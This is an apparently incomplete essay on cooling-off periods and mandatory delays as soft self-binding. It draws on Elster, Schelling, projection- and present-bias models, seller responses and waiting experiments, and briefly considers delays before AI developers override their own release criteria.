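# Cooling-off periods and mandatory delays as a mild form of self-binding

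## What a cooling-off period is and how it differs from a ban

A cooling-off period is a delay that a rule imposes between making a decision and the decision becoming final. Governments attach such periods to gun sales, marriages, divorces, medical procedures and consumer contracts, and a few people set them up for themselves. Anger, enthusiasm and craving often pass within hours or days, so someone who has to wait may drop a plan they would never have made when calm. Anyone who still wants to go ahead when the period ends can do so.

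The German armed forces have a very short cooling-off period. Under section 6(1) of the Wehrbeschwerdeordnung, the code that governs soldiers' complaints, a soldier may not lodge a complaint until one night has passed since he learned of the grievance, and he must lodge it within a month. Germany's Federal Administrative Court applied the rule in BVerwG (2026), a case about orders to undergo a medical examination. The soldier had received one order on 12 November 2024 and dated his complaint 13 November. The court treated the complaint as timely but rejected it on the merits. Even after the night's wait, his complaint accused the personnel office of deliberate harassment. The rule allowed it because any soldier who still wants to complain after the night has passed may do so.

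An army that wanted fewer angry complaints could have banned some of them instead. When people impose such rules on themselves, a ban is hard self-binding and a delay is soft. Hard self-binding removes an option from one's later self, or attaches consequences severe enough to rule it out. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, the social theorist Jon Elster gives the example of a list that Missouri opened in 1996 for compulsive gamblers. Anyone who signs it loses the right to board the state's casino riverboats for life, and a signer who boards anyway forfeits any winnings and risks a charge of criminal trespass.

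Soft self-binding leaves an option open but delays it, so that the person acts only on a wish that lasts. The economist Thomas Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, suggested that a smoker pay $100 to a despised political candidate for every cigarette smoked without twenty-four hours' notice. The smoker pays no penalty for a cigarette planned a day ahead. Whether a delay is soft or hard self-binding depends on circumstances, though. A mandatory one-week wait amounts to a ban on taking an opportunity that expires sooner.

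A delay has to outlast a hot state, a temporary condition such as anger, craving or deadline pressure in which a person or group wants something it would not want before or after. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* describes the same kind of episode without the metaphor of heat. It discusses decisive acts about which a person's preferences at the moment of acting differ from the ones they held earlier. Schelling's examples include scratching, stage fright and attempted suicide.

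That description leaves open which set of preferences should win. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, reports the traditional view that people bind themselves when calm to prevent impassioned decisions later. But people sometimes want to act before their emotions cool. After the Second World War, many Belgians wanted collaborators tried quickly because they remembered that the public's willingness to punish severely had faded after the First. A mandatory wait would have favoured the preferences Belgians held a few years later, when they were calmer, over those they held while angry. Anyone who writes a cooling-off rule makes the same choice, and needs a reason to think the calmer judgement is better for the decision at hand.

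### Four forms of delay

Writers use the terms "waiting period" and "cooling-off period" loosely. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experimental study of how people make formal rules, uses "waiting periods" for laws that put time between a choice and acting on it, such as those on firearms, abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption. It uses "cooling-off periods" only for laws that let consumers undo large purchases or contracts. These laws can be divided more finely by what happens if nobody involved does anything after the first decision.

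| Form | Definition | Who must act for the first decision to stand | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A required interval between asking for something and getting it | The person who asked, if he or she has to come back for it; nobody, if delivery is automatic | The request dies, or delivery goes ahead |
| Right to cancel (also rescission or withdrawal) | A period after the signing of a contract in which one party may undo it without giving a reason | Nobody | The contract stands |
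| Notice period | A required interval between announcing a change of rule and the change taking effect | Nobody | The change takes effect |
| Confirmation rule | A rule under which a decision lapses unless its makers repeat it after the wait | Whoever made the decision | The decision lapses |

The last column matters because many people, at the end of a wait, neither firmly want the thing nor firmly regret it. They are busy or have forgotten. Suppose a hundred people sign a contract. When the wait ends, twenty-five want it enough to fill in a form to keep it, fifteen regret it enough to fill in a form to cancel it, and sixty do nothing. Eighty-five contracts survive if people have a right to cancel, but only twenty-five survive if they must confirm. The wait and people's feelings are the same in both cases, so the whole gap of sixty comes from inertia, which preserves the contract under a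 right to cancel and ends it under a confirmation rule. We therefore can't conclude from a low cancellation rate that few people had regrets, or from a low confirmation rate that most did.

The forms also differ in what a person can do in the meantime. A buyer with a right to cancel usually has the goods already, while a buyer in a waiting period does not. This hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, but it matters a great deal for a gun, because a shooting can't be undone. A legislature that wants a delay to prevent shootings has to put it before the handover. The German complaint rule is an unusual waiting period because the wait starts with the grievance, not with a request. A soldier who does nothing after the first night has no complaint on file, so inertia works against complaining.

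A delay can also be one-way, so that tightening a limit takes effect at once but loosening it only after a wait. Someone with a monthly spending limit could lower it tonight but would have to wait a week to raise it. Whoever designs such a rule has to judge beforehand which way the hot state will push people. If they judge correctly, a person who turns cautious loses no time, whereas a two-way delay would also hold up a gambler who wants to stop. Schelling's list of self-command techniques includes a rule of this kind, "requiring notice before relapse, with notice subject to withdrawal".

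### Elster on delay as precommitment

Precommitment is the usual academic name for binding oneself in advance. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound*, describes people who try to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and inconsistency over time. They remove options, attach penalties to them, delay access to them, or keep themselves from learning that the options exist. *Explaining Social Behavior* lists delay as one of five devices, and saving money illustrates how it differs from two of the others. A Christmas savings club that refuses early withdrawals removes the option of spending the money. An account with a penalty for early withdrawal keeps that option but charges for it. Someone who invests in illiquid assets can still get at the money, but only some time after deciding to.

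Elster thinks self-imposed delays can work against cravings. A drinker can lock the liquor in a safe with a timer, or keep none at home, so that every drink requires a trip to the shop. Disulfiram, a drug that deters drinking by making anyone who drinks alcohol violently ill, also imposes a delay, because a patient has to stop taking it for two days before a drink becomes safe.

His most detailed case is a cocaine clinic in Denver that treated doctors. A patient could write a letter to the State Board of Medical Examiners confessing to drug use and asking the board to revoke his or her licence. If the patient tested positive for cocaine, the letter went out automatically. To leave the arrangement, the patient had to submit a notarised declaration of withdrawal and wait two weeks before collecting the letter. A patient who took the declaration back during those two weeks stayed in, and any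 new attempt to leave required another two weeks' notice. The delay applied only to leaving, so a patient who decided to stay could cancel the withdrawal immediately. Many patients started the withdrawal procedure, but all of them called it off before the two weeks were up.

The evidence for that result is thin. Elster gives no number of patients and no comparison group, and the patients were volunteers with a career to lose. The case is still useful because it combines hard and soft binding. The letter was meant to deter cocaine use, but without a delay before patients could collect it, an hour's craving would have been enough to remove the threat.

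Anger and infatuation look like even better targets for delay, because emotions tend to fade fast and almost any obstacle to immediate action should help. Yet Elster observes that people rarely impose delays on themselves to counteract passion, and suggests that they may lack the technology to do so. The one exception he allows is "covenant marriage", an option in Arkansas, Arizona and Louisiana. Couples in a covenant marriage can typically divorce only after two years of separation, instead of the usual six months. Less than 1 percent of marrying couples choose it, and some of them presumably do so to signal commitment to each other, so even that figure overstates how many want protection from their own later passions.

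Missing technology is probably only part of the explanation. A drinker can set the timer in the morning because he knows the craving will return that evening, but a quarrel comes without warning. Calm people may also underestimate how different they will be when angry, an error economists call projection bias. Counting to ten, the one delay available to everyone, requires a detachment that, as Elster remarks, people tend to lack in the heat of the moment.

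So someone else usually has to enforce the delay, and that person must be able to resist the one who asked for it. Elster tells of Samuel Coleridge, who hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops by force, then told him that a shocking emergency had arisen and so the earlier instructions no longer counted. Mao Tse-tung told his staff to ignore any orders he gave after taking sleeping pills. One night, after taking them, he ordered an invitation to the American table tennis team. His aide asked whether his words counted, and Mao said they did. That invitation began relations between China and the United States, so a decision that breaks a person's own rule is not always a bad one. But Coleridge's emergency and Mao's opportunity would have sounded much alike to the person enforcing the rule.

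Elster considers organisations more reliable guardians than hired men or aides, provided they have a duty to hold firm. Norwegian law lets people commit themselves irreversibly to three weeks of psychiatric treatment, but doctors have a right, not an obligation, to keep them there. He thinks the scheme does not work, and would work only if patients could sue a hospital for releasing them early at their own request.

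### Who imposes the delay, and why

Most of the delays that researchers have studied are not self-binding. Elster calls it state paternalism when a state makes people wait for a gun, an abortion or a divorce, or gives shoppers a few days to cancel a purchase. He distinguishes this from "state-assisted self-paternalism", in which the state offers a device and citizens choose whether to use it. Covenant marriage and the Missouri gambling list are examples of the latter.

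People who sign up for a delay know they have a problem and want help with it, so a good result among them may not carry over to everyone else. A law that applies to all buyers also delays people who were never in a hot state, for whom the wait is only a burden. Its average effect can therefore look small even if it greatly helps the few who needed it.

Self-binding is harder to distinguish from binding others when a group adopts the rule. Elster once regarded constitutions as a form of self-binding but changed his mind, partly because of the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he repeats the remark, Elster finds it too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. Majorities use constitutions to bind minorities, and the living use them to bind their successors.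 The same doubt applies to a company, where the managers who adopt a delay may not be the ones who later have to wait.

Cooling off is also only one of several things that a delay can accomplish:

- It gives the person time to gather information, so that a change of mind may come from learning something and owe nothing to a change of mood.
- It lets outsiders object. The old practice of announcing a marriage in church some weeks ahead invited anyone who knew of an impediment to speak up.
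- It gives officials time to check eligibility, as when police look into a gun buyer's criminal record.
- It allows time to prepare, for instance to put safeguards in place before something risky begins.
- It adds trouble and expense, which puts some people off whatever their state of mind.

A single waiting period can do several of these at once. If gun deaths fall after a state introduces a wait, the buyers may have calmed down, or the police may have had time to find a disqualifying conviction. Researchers can sometimes separate these effects, for example where a state checks records instantly but still makes buyers wait. Often they cannot, and then evidence that waiting helps does not show that cooling off is the reason.

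AI developers have begun to write rules for themselves that involve delay. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer describes the basic idea as an "if-then commitment". If a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must hold it back until specified safeguards are in place. This wait gives the developer time to prepare those safeguards. Release criteria are the conditions a model must meet before release, and an override means releasing a model that fails one of them, or loosening the criterion so that the model passes. Companies differ in which overrides they allow, but the people deciding on one may well be under deadline pressure, with a finished product waiting and a rival's launch in the news.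 A ban on overrides would be hard self-binding. The question is whether developers should instead face a mandatory delay before any override takes effect, and whether evidence on waiting in other fields gives good reason to expect such a delay to work.

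## What theory predicts about when a delay helps

Economists have described two errors that a delay might correct. A buyer with projection bias expects her present feelings to last longer than they will. A buyer with present bias may know how she will feel later, but gives extra weight to whatever happens now. Both can make purchases they regret, but they need different kinds of delay, and a rule designed for one error can fail to correct the other.

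### Projection bias

People usually know which way their feelings will change but underestimate how far. A hungry shopper knows she will be less hungry after dinner and still buys too much food. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned this observation into a formula. They write u(c, s) for the enjoyment, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger, mood or craving. A person now in state s′ predicts her enjoyment in a future state s as

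predicted u(c, s) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does now.

Some of the best evidence for the formula comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time when they could expect to be either hungry or full. Among those who would be full, 26 percent picked an unhealthy snack if they were full when choosing, and 42 percent if they were hungry. Among those who would be hungry, the figures were 56 and 78 percent. So the workers did allow for their future hunger, but their choices were still roughly a third of the way back toward what they would have picked for their current state.

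The same error distorts the purchase of anything that lasts. Suppose a good lasts D days, is worth m to its owner on an average day, and costs P. She should buy it if D × m is more than P. On a day when she happens to value it at v, however, she perceives a net gain of

D × m + α × D × (v − m) − P

For example, a shopper is considering a $250 rowing machine that would last 100 days and give her $2 worth of enjoyment on an average day. It is worth $200 to her, so she would lose $50 by buying it. She visits the shop just after watching a regatta, when a day's rowing seems worth $5. If α is 0.4, she thinks the machine is worth 200 + 0.4 × 100 × (5 − 2) = $320, and she buys it. A few days later, back in her average mood, she values the machine at $200 and would undo the purchase if she could.

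The same woman would undervalue the machine on a dull day, but the two kinds of mistake don't cancel out, because she can come back tomorrow if she wrongly stays away but can't undo a purchase. Loewenstein and colleagues show that projection bias therefore leads to too many purchases when people have repeated chances to buy. In the example, she buys on any day when she values rowing at $3.25 or more. If one day in ten is like that, the chance that she buys within thirty visits is 96 percent. If she has to confirm each purchase on a later day, when her mood no longer depends on how she felt in the shop, only one visit in a hundred ends in a purchase, and the chance over thirty visits falls to 26 percent.

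American state and federal laws let consumers rescind certain purchases within a few days, and Loewenstein and colleagues interpret these laws as protection against projection bias. They also expect such laws to change how sellers behave, because a seller who bears the cost of returns has less reason to stir up enthusiasm that will fade within days.

A confirmation rule guards against purchases made in a high mood, but it can also block a good purchase if the buyer has to confirm in a low mood. If the price drops to $170, the rowing machine is worth $30 more than it costs. But if she has to confirm on a dull day, when rowing seems worth only $1, she values the machine at $160 and lets the purchase lapse.

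A calmer judgement is not always more accurate. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey that asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer. Only 10 percent of healthy people said yes, compared with 42 percent of current cancer patients. The healthy respondents were presumably calmer, but they had to imagine a state the patients were already in. A delay helps against projection bias when it brings people closer to the state in which they will live with the decision, and being calm is only a rough indication of that.

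How long the delay should be depends on how fast the feeling fades. Suppose the regatta-goer's extra $3 of enthusiasm halves every day. If we ignore the little extra enjoyment she gets while it fades, she would change her mind after two days. If it shrinks by only a tenth each day, she would need more than a week, so a three-day right to cancel would expire before she changed her mind.

It also matters whether she has the machine at home during those days. People value things more once they own them, and they fail to foresee this. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues report, people given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to give it up, while people without one would pay only $1.85. A buyer who counts on her right to cancel may therefore grow attached to the machine. A waiting period before delivery avoids this problem.

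### Present bias

Present bias concerns the weight that people give to future feelings, even when they predict those feelings correctly. Economists usually model it with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a formula that David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. A person who will get enjoyment u₀ now, u₁ in the next period, u₂ in the one after that and so on values the whole stream at

u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

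Here δ represents ordinary discounting, which steadily reduces the value of an outcome the further in the future it is. The factor β, which is below 1, further reduces the value of everything that does not happen now, by the same proportion whether it is a week or a year away.

Suppose a traveller can book a hotel for tonight on credit. The night is worth 100 to her, but repaying the loan next month will mean giving up other things worth 150. For simplicity, suppose δ is 1, and let β be 0.6. Tonight she compares 100 with 0.6 × 150 = 90, sees a gain of 10, and books. On any earlier day she would have judged it a bad deal.

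If she has to book a week before her stay, the pleasure and the repayment both lie in the future. β then applies to both, so she computes 0.6 × 100 − 0.6 × 150 = −30 and doesn't book. The delay changes her decision only by removing the extra weight she gave the night in the hotel when it was immediate, not by calming her down or giving her new information.

The delay helps only if it postpones the cost as well as the benefit. Suppose the night instead costs her 80, which she has to give up today. If she can stay at once, the night is worth 100 − 80 = 20 to her, and she should buy it. If a rule makes her pay today but wait a week for the room, she values it at 0.6 × 100 − 80 = −20 and turns down a night she should have taken.

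The delay also fails if she can decide again at the end. Suppose that, in the original example, she can book at the desk when the week is over and go straight up to her room. The pleasure is immediate again, so she again computes a gain of 10, and the week has made no difference. A rule against present bias should hold people to the decision they made in advance, so the traveller needs one that makes her order ahead. Schelling's smoker, who has to give a day's notice of each cigarette, orders ahead in this way. A confirmation rule suits the regatta-goer, because projection bias is countered by relying on the decision made after the feeling has passed.

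The two errors also differ in whether people can foresee them. Loewenstein and colleagues note that a present-biased person can be fully aware of her inconsistency, whereas nobody can be aware of a misprediction while making it. Someone who mispredicts might still know in general that she overbuys when hungry. The contrast fits Elster's observation that people use delays against their cravings, which they can foresee, but rarely against their passions.

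It is often hard to tell which error a buyer has made. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that members of three New England health clubs who chose a flat monthly fee ended up paying $17 a visit, when they could have paid $10 under another contract. The researchers thought the members had signed up to commit themselves to exercise and had overestimated their self-control. Loewenstein and colleagues add that the members may have expected the enthusiasm they felt on the day they joined to last. Either way, a delay of a few days might not have helped much. *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a research paper from the Australian state's consumer regulator, Consumer Affairs Victoria, points out that enthusiasm for a gym can take some time to wear off. It concludes that short delays are better suited to purchases made in hot states than to some forms of present bias, where regret arrives slowly.

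### Asymmetric paternalism

A wait that rescues some buyers also holds up others who knew what they wanted. The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues, among them Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, proposed a test for such rules in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They call a rule asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make errors and costs everyone else little or nothing. If a fraction q of people err, the rule gains each of them B, and it costs each of the others C, then the rule does more good than harm when

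q × B > (1 − q) × C

A three-day wait for the rowing machine saves an impulsive buyer $50. It costs a keen rower, who gets $4 of enjoyment a day, at most $12. The wait is therefore worth having if more than about one buyer in five is impulsive. If the shop needs three days to deliver anyway, the rule costs the keen rower almost nothing and is worth having even if very few buyers are impulsive. The test is attractive because people who disagree about how often buyers are irrational can still agree on a rule that costs rational buyers very little. In a passage quoted by Consumer Affairs Victoria, Camerer describes the burden of a cooling-off rule on buyers who do not act on impulse as "an unnecessary three-day wait".

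Critics cited by Consumer Affairs Victoria argue that buyers suffer a real loss when they cannot complete a purchase at once, and that the burden on some traders is heavy. Another objection is that people learn from their mistakes, so a rule that undoes the mistakes also stops the learning. This objection seems weaker for decisions made in hot states, because people have trouble learning to avoid an error they do not notice while making it. Someone who buys a house or a car every ten years also gets little practice.

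The benefit B can also be close to zero. A couple who have negotiated a building contract for months have already had time to reconsider, and Consumer Affairs Victoria observes that in such markets people who are going to withdraw do so before they sign.

### How sellers respond

The analysis so far has held the price fixed, but a seller who knows that buyers can back out will set a different price, and may sell in a different way. Rekaiti and Van den Bergh's 2000 comparison of European consumer laws, as summarised by Consumer Affairs Victoria, contains one argument that this should help buyers. A doorstep salesman can have a "situational monopoly". Competitors exist, but the customer wrongly believes that there are none, or that finding one would cost too much, so the salesman can charge a monopolist's price. If she can cancel, she has a few days to look for other sellers after he has gone.

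Michel and Stenzel (2019), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, compare two rules for a monopolist whose customers have projection bias. Under the first, a buyer signs a letter of intent, waits, and then has to confirm. Under the second, she buys at once but may return the product when it arrives. They find that neither rule is always better for consumers.

Here is an example of how this happens in their model, using invented numbers. On any day half of consumers are keen and half are lukewarm, and a person's mood now doesn't affect their mood the next time. The product is worth 120 to someone who is keen when she uses it and 20 to someone who is lukewarm, so on average it is worth 70. If α is 0.5, a keen consumer expects it to be worth 95 and a lukewarm one expects 45. The seller's best price depends on what the product costs to make.

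| Cost to make | Rule | Price | Who ends up with the product | Average gain per consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | None | 95 | The keen half | −12.5 |
| 24 | Wait and confirm | 45 | Everyone | 25 |
| 24 | Right to return | 120 | The quarter who are keen twice | 0 |
| 40 | None | 95 | The keen half | −12.5 |
| 40 | Wait and confirm | 95 | The quarter who are keen twice | −6.25 |
| 40 | Right to return | 120 | The quarter who are keen twice | 0 |

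With no confirmation rule, the seller earns the most by charging 95 and selling only to keen consumers, who overpay. If they have to confirm later, half of them drop out. If each unit costs the seller 24, the seller then earns more by cutting the price to 45 and selling to everybody, so the rule helps even people who never change their minds. If each unit costs 40, a price of 45 leaves almost no margin, so the seller keeps charging 95 and the rule only reduces the number of people who overpay.

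With a right to return, by contrast, the buyer makes her final decision after the product arrives, when she knows what it is worth to her. She therefore never keeps a product that is worth less to her than she paid. But the seller can now charge 120, because a buyer who is keen on the product when it arrives will pay that much, so consumers gain nothing either. The model assumes that returns are free and that nobody learns anything about the product while waiting. Michel and Stenzel also show that a seller will not always offer returns voluntarily when consumers would benefit.

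Other models also give mixed results. Krähmer and Strausz (2015), in *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, find that sellers redesign their contracts when the law requires a right to withdraw, and that the requirement can raise or lower welfare. Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, weigh what a buyer learns by trying a product against the value the product loses while she has it. They think this trade-off can justify a right to withdraw, at least as a default the parties can change.

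Sellers can also respond by trying to make customers stick to the purchase. Hoeppner (2012), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, argues that a right to cancel gives a salesman reason to seek compliance that outlasts the cancellation period. One technique is to have customers fill in the sales agreement themselves, because people like to act consistently with what they have done. The psychologist Robert Cialdini found sales organisations using it in response to cooling-off laws. Hoeppner proposes replacing the right to cancel with a confirmation rule, under which the law presumes that customers have withdrawn unless they confirm. The same problem could arise without a seller, wherever someone else wants the decision-maker to keep to a decision through the delay.

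### Discretion, delay and ban compared

A small model can show when a delay beats its two obvious alternatives, which are to let people do as they like and to forbid the thing outright. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Someone has adopted a rule and now wants to break it. With probability p the wish is mistaken, and acting on it costs H. Otherwise the wish is sound, and acting on it gains G. A wait makes a share s of the mistaken wishes lapse, and it costs c whenever the wish was sound. The expected values are

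- discretion: (1 − p) × G − p × H
- delay: (1 − p) × (G − c) − p × (1 − s) × H
- ban: 0

With H = 10, G = 6 and c = 1, the best policy depends on p and s.

| Share of wishes that are mistaken (p) | Share of mistaken wishes that lapse (s) | Discretion | Delay | Ban | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | Delay |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 | Ban |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0 | Discretion |

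A delay is better than discretion when the harm it prevents, p × s × H, exceeds the loss from holding up sound wishes, (1 − p) × c. It is better than a ban when the net gain from the sound wishes it lets through, (1 − p) × (G − c), exceeds the harm from the mistaken wishes that survive the wait, p × (1 − s) × H.

The case for a delay depends heavily on whether the hot state fades before the wait ends. If 60 percent of mistaken wishes lapse, delay is the best policy for any p between about 14 and 56 percent, and a rule-maker who can only guess at p has a fair chance of being in that range. If only 20 percent lapse, the range shrinks to between 33 and 38 percent. A wish that comes from a lasting incentive, such as a bonus or a standing rivalry, will usually outlast the wait, so a delay is rarely the right choice for it.

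The harm must also not occur during the wait. Suppose in the first case people act at once and have a right to cancel. Sound wishes no longer have to wait, so c falls to zero. But if half the harm is done before anyone cancels, mistaken wishes that lapse still do 5 units of harm each. The expected value is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5) = −0.5, which is worse than a ban.

A delay also helps only if waiting does little harm when the wish is sound. If the opportunity behind a sound wish disappears during the wait, c equals G, and people lose the whole benefit of being allowed to act. They still act on the mistaken wishes that outlast the delay, so in the first case the delay is worth −2, as bad as discretion. Under a confirmation rule, people may also fail to confirm sound wishes out of inertia. If a fifth of sound wishes lapse this way, the delay in the first case is worth 0.5 × 0.8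 × 5 − 2 = 0, no better than a ban.

Very large harms favour a ban even if mistakes are rare, which matters for decisions such as AI releases. If p stays at 0.1 and s at 0.6 but H rises from 10 to 100, discretion is worth −4.6 and delay 0.5, so delay is still slightly better than a ban. Once H passes 112.5, a ban is better, because the expected harm from the 40 percent of mistaken wishes that outlast the wait exceeds the benefit from the sound ones.

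The model treats p and s as fixed, although the rule may change both. Some people will decide more carelessly if they know they can back out, and others will not bother to start something they would have to defend a week later. Estimating p is harder than estimating s, because someone in a hot state would put p close to zero and whoever writes the rule has to guess what mistakes other people will make. Researchers can estimate s better by making some people wait, letting others act at once, and comparing what they do.

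## Experiments that make people wait

To measure how often rash wishes lapse, a researcher first has to provoke some, and the ultimatum game is an easy way to do this. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, say €10. If the other player, the responder, accepts, they divide it that way; otherwise both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single euro, but most people reject offers that low, and anger seems to be a large part of the reason.

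### Anger at an unfair offer

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, ran the ultimatum game with 168 undergraduates at Maastricht University. Half the responders answered the offer as soon as they saw it, then filled in a questionnaire. The other half saw the offer, spent about ten minutes on the questionnaire, and then answered. Responders who answered immediately accepted none of the €1 offers and 16 percent of the €2 offers, while those who waited accepted 66 and 75 percent. The delay made no significant difference to how often responders accepted higher offers.

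The gap for low offers is very unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain because each version of the game had only 42 responders, and only some of them received a low offer. During the ten minutes, some responders answered trivial questions, such as what their favourite colour was, some did intelligence-test puzzles, and some gave opinions on social justice. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between these groups, but the groups were so small that Grimm and Mengel could have detected only a very large difference.

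Given how responders behaved, the delay also lowered the proposer's most profitable offer, from €5 when the answer came at once to €1 when it came after ten minutes. Anger costs the responder money after an unfair offer, but the prospect of it deters such offers. A negotiator who is known to cool off may therefore receive worse offers.

In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) tested a longer wait online with 1,250 people, most of them students. Proposers had ten units to divide and could either split them equally or keep eight. Responders answered immediately and learned only afterwards that they could change their answer. They were emailed a link 24 hours later, and about 93 percent of those who had received the unequal offer used the link. Some participants received €1 in cash for each unit, while others received a lottery ticket worth €1 on average, with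 a chance at one of six €500 prizes. The lottery was meant to make the stakes feel high at no extra cost.

| Payment | Responders offered two units | Rejected at first | Rejected a day later | Changed to accepting | Changed to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 94 | 40 (43%) | 37 (39%) | 9 | 6 |
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 31 (28%) | 23 (21%) | 11 | 3 |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works if people think the stakes are high. The evidence for this is weak. The fall in rejections in the lottery group is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.029), but a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The contrast between the groups also depends on very few people, since nine changed to accepting in the cash group and eleven in the lottery group.

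The delay may not have reduced anyone's anger, either. Asked how they had felt when making their final decision a day after the offer, responders who had been offered two units recalled more anger and envy than those offered five, and the lottery group recalled about as much anger as the cash group. Nine of the eleven people in the lottery group who switched to accepting explained that two tickets were better than none. They seem to have found a reason to accept despite their anger.

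If we treat every rejection of a low offer as a mistake, we can use these results to estimate s, the share of mistaken wishes that lapse during a wait. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, the ten-minute wait removed about two-thirds of rejections. In the online experiment, 35 percent of those who first rejected the unequal offer changed their minds in the lottery group, and 23 percent did in the cash group. In the previous section's invented example, a delay was the best policy over a wide range of cases when s was 60 percent and hardly ever when it was 20 percent, so these estimates cover almost the whole range that matters.

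The ten-minute wait changed more minds than the day-long one. One likely reason is that the Maastricht students had not yet answered when their wait began, while the online responders had. Oechssler and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to reverse a decision, and that their experiment therefore understates the effect of cooling off. If so, a waiting period before a decision should have more effect than a chance to revise it afterwards, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether it does.

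### Waiting to choose and waiting to receive

If people are impatient because of present bias, a wait between a choice and its consequences should help, but a wait before the choice should not, as the hotel example showed. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) tested this prediction in *Waiting to Choose* by giving people dull work and letting them put it off.

Imas and colleagues recruited 122 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid each of them $20. The work was counting the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, which took about a minute per table. Participants divided the tables between two one-hour work periods, and postponing work usually meant having to do more of it. For example, they could do 40 tables in the first period, 60 in the second, or a mixture. Working faster did not end the session sooner, but anyone who finished early had the rest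 of the hour free. The researchers divided participants into four groups, which differed only in when they saw the options, when they chose, and when they worked.

| Group | Before the work | Average tables assigned to the first work period |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Saw the options, chose, and started at once | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | Saw the options, waited an hour, chose, and started at once | 35.4 |
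| Advance commitment | Saw the options, chose, and started an hour later | 31.6 |
| Uninformed wait | Waited an hour, saw the options, chose, and started at once | 29.1 |

Having people wait an hour before choosing increased the work they assigned to the first period by five tables. Having them choose an hour before working increased it by only about one table, which could easily be chance. The waiting group also put off significantly less work than the group that committed in advance (p = 0.04), the reverse of what present bias predicts. But with about thirty people in each group, the effect of committing in advance could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +6 tables. Imas and colleagues estimate that participants had some present bias (β of about 0.91), but think something else explains most of the effect of waiting.

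Their explanation draws on a model by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson in which people look impatient because they cannot picture the future clearly. Someone who has only a vague idea of how unpleasant tomorrow's work will be relies partly on a guess about what such things are usually like. The weight she gives to the picture in her mind is

1 / (1 + noise / spread)

where noise is the variance of her errors in imagining the outcome, and spread is how much such outcomes vary in general. If the two are equal, the weight is one half, so she reacts to only half of any difference between one future outcome and another. If thinking it over cuts the noise to a third, the weight rises to three-quarters and she looks more patient, even though her tastes have not changed.

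On this account a wait helps only people who know what they will have to decide, and the group that waited without seeing the options behaved much like the group that chose at once. A second experiment, with 72 people in a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, supports the same conclusion. Participants could not get advice, because they could not use their phones or talk to one another, but an hour's wait still moved about four tables to the first period. After choosing, they answered seven trick questions that test whether people stop to think, such as the price of a ball that costs a dollar less than a bat when the two together cost $1.10. They had not known the questions were coming, and those who had waited did no better on them, so the hour did not make people more thoughtful in general. A waiting period should therefore start when the full proposal is available, since time spent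 waiting for the details may not help.

Imas and colleagues then ran a field experiment at a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon worth one bag of flour, plus another bag for each day they held on to it, up to five. Some customers could redeem the coupon the same day. Others had to wait a day to claim the first bag, and each later bag was also delayed by a day. The share who took a single bag at the first opportunity was 25 percent without the wait and 9 percent with it.

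Imas and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in that comparison. Customers who could redeem at once were already in the shop, while everyone else had to come back. The later redemptions are also less encouraging. Among customers who passed up the first opportunity, those who had been made to wait redeemed 0.73 days sooner than the others, usually for four bags, while more of the others held out for all five. Imas and colleagues attribute this to selection, because the least patient customers in the immediate group had already redeemed. But selection can't distort the average over all customers. The wait prevented the most impatient choice, but by these figures the customers who had to wait collected no more flour on average than the others.

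Committing in advance may matter more for food that is tempting at the moment of choice. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* reports on two home grocery delivery programmes in which people's immediate choices differed substantially from those they had made in advance. About half of them accepted an offer to commit to their advance choices. Those who accepted tended to be more consistent than those who declined, which suggests that people with serious self-control problems are less likely to recognise them. A voluntary delay may also attract mostly people who need it least.

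### A wait before grocery shopping

In *Behavioral Food Subsidies*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2020) tested a delay before choosing in ordinary shops across the United States. They recruited low-income shoppers through a smartphone app, offered most of them 30 percent off certain foods, up to $10 a trip, and used photographs of their receipts to identify what they had bought. The main analysis covers 805 shoppers and 2,767 trips.

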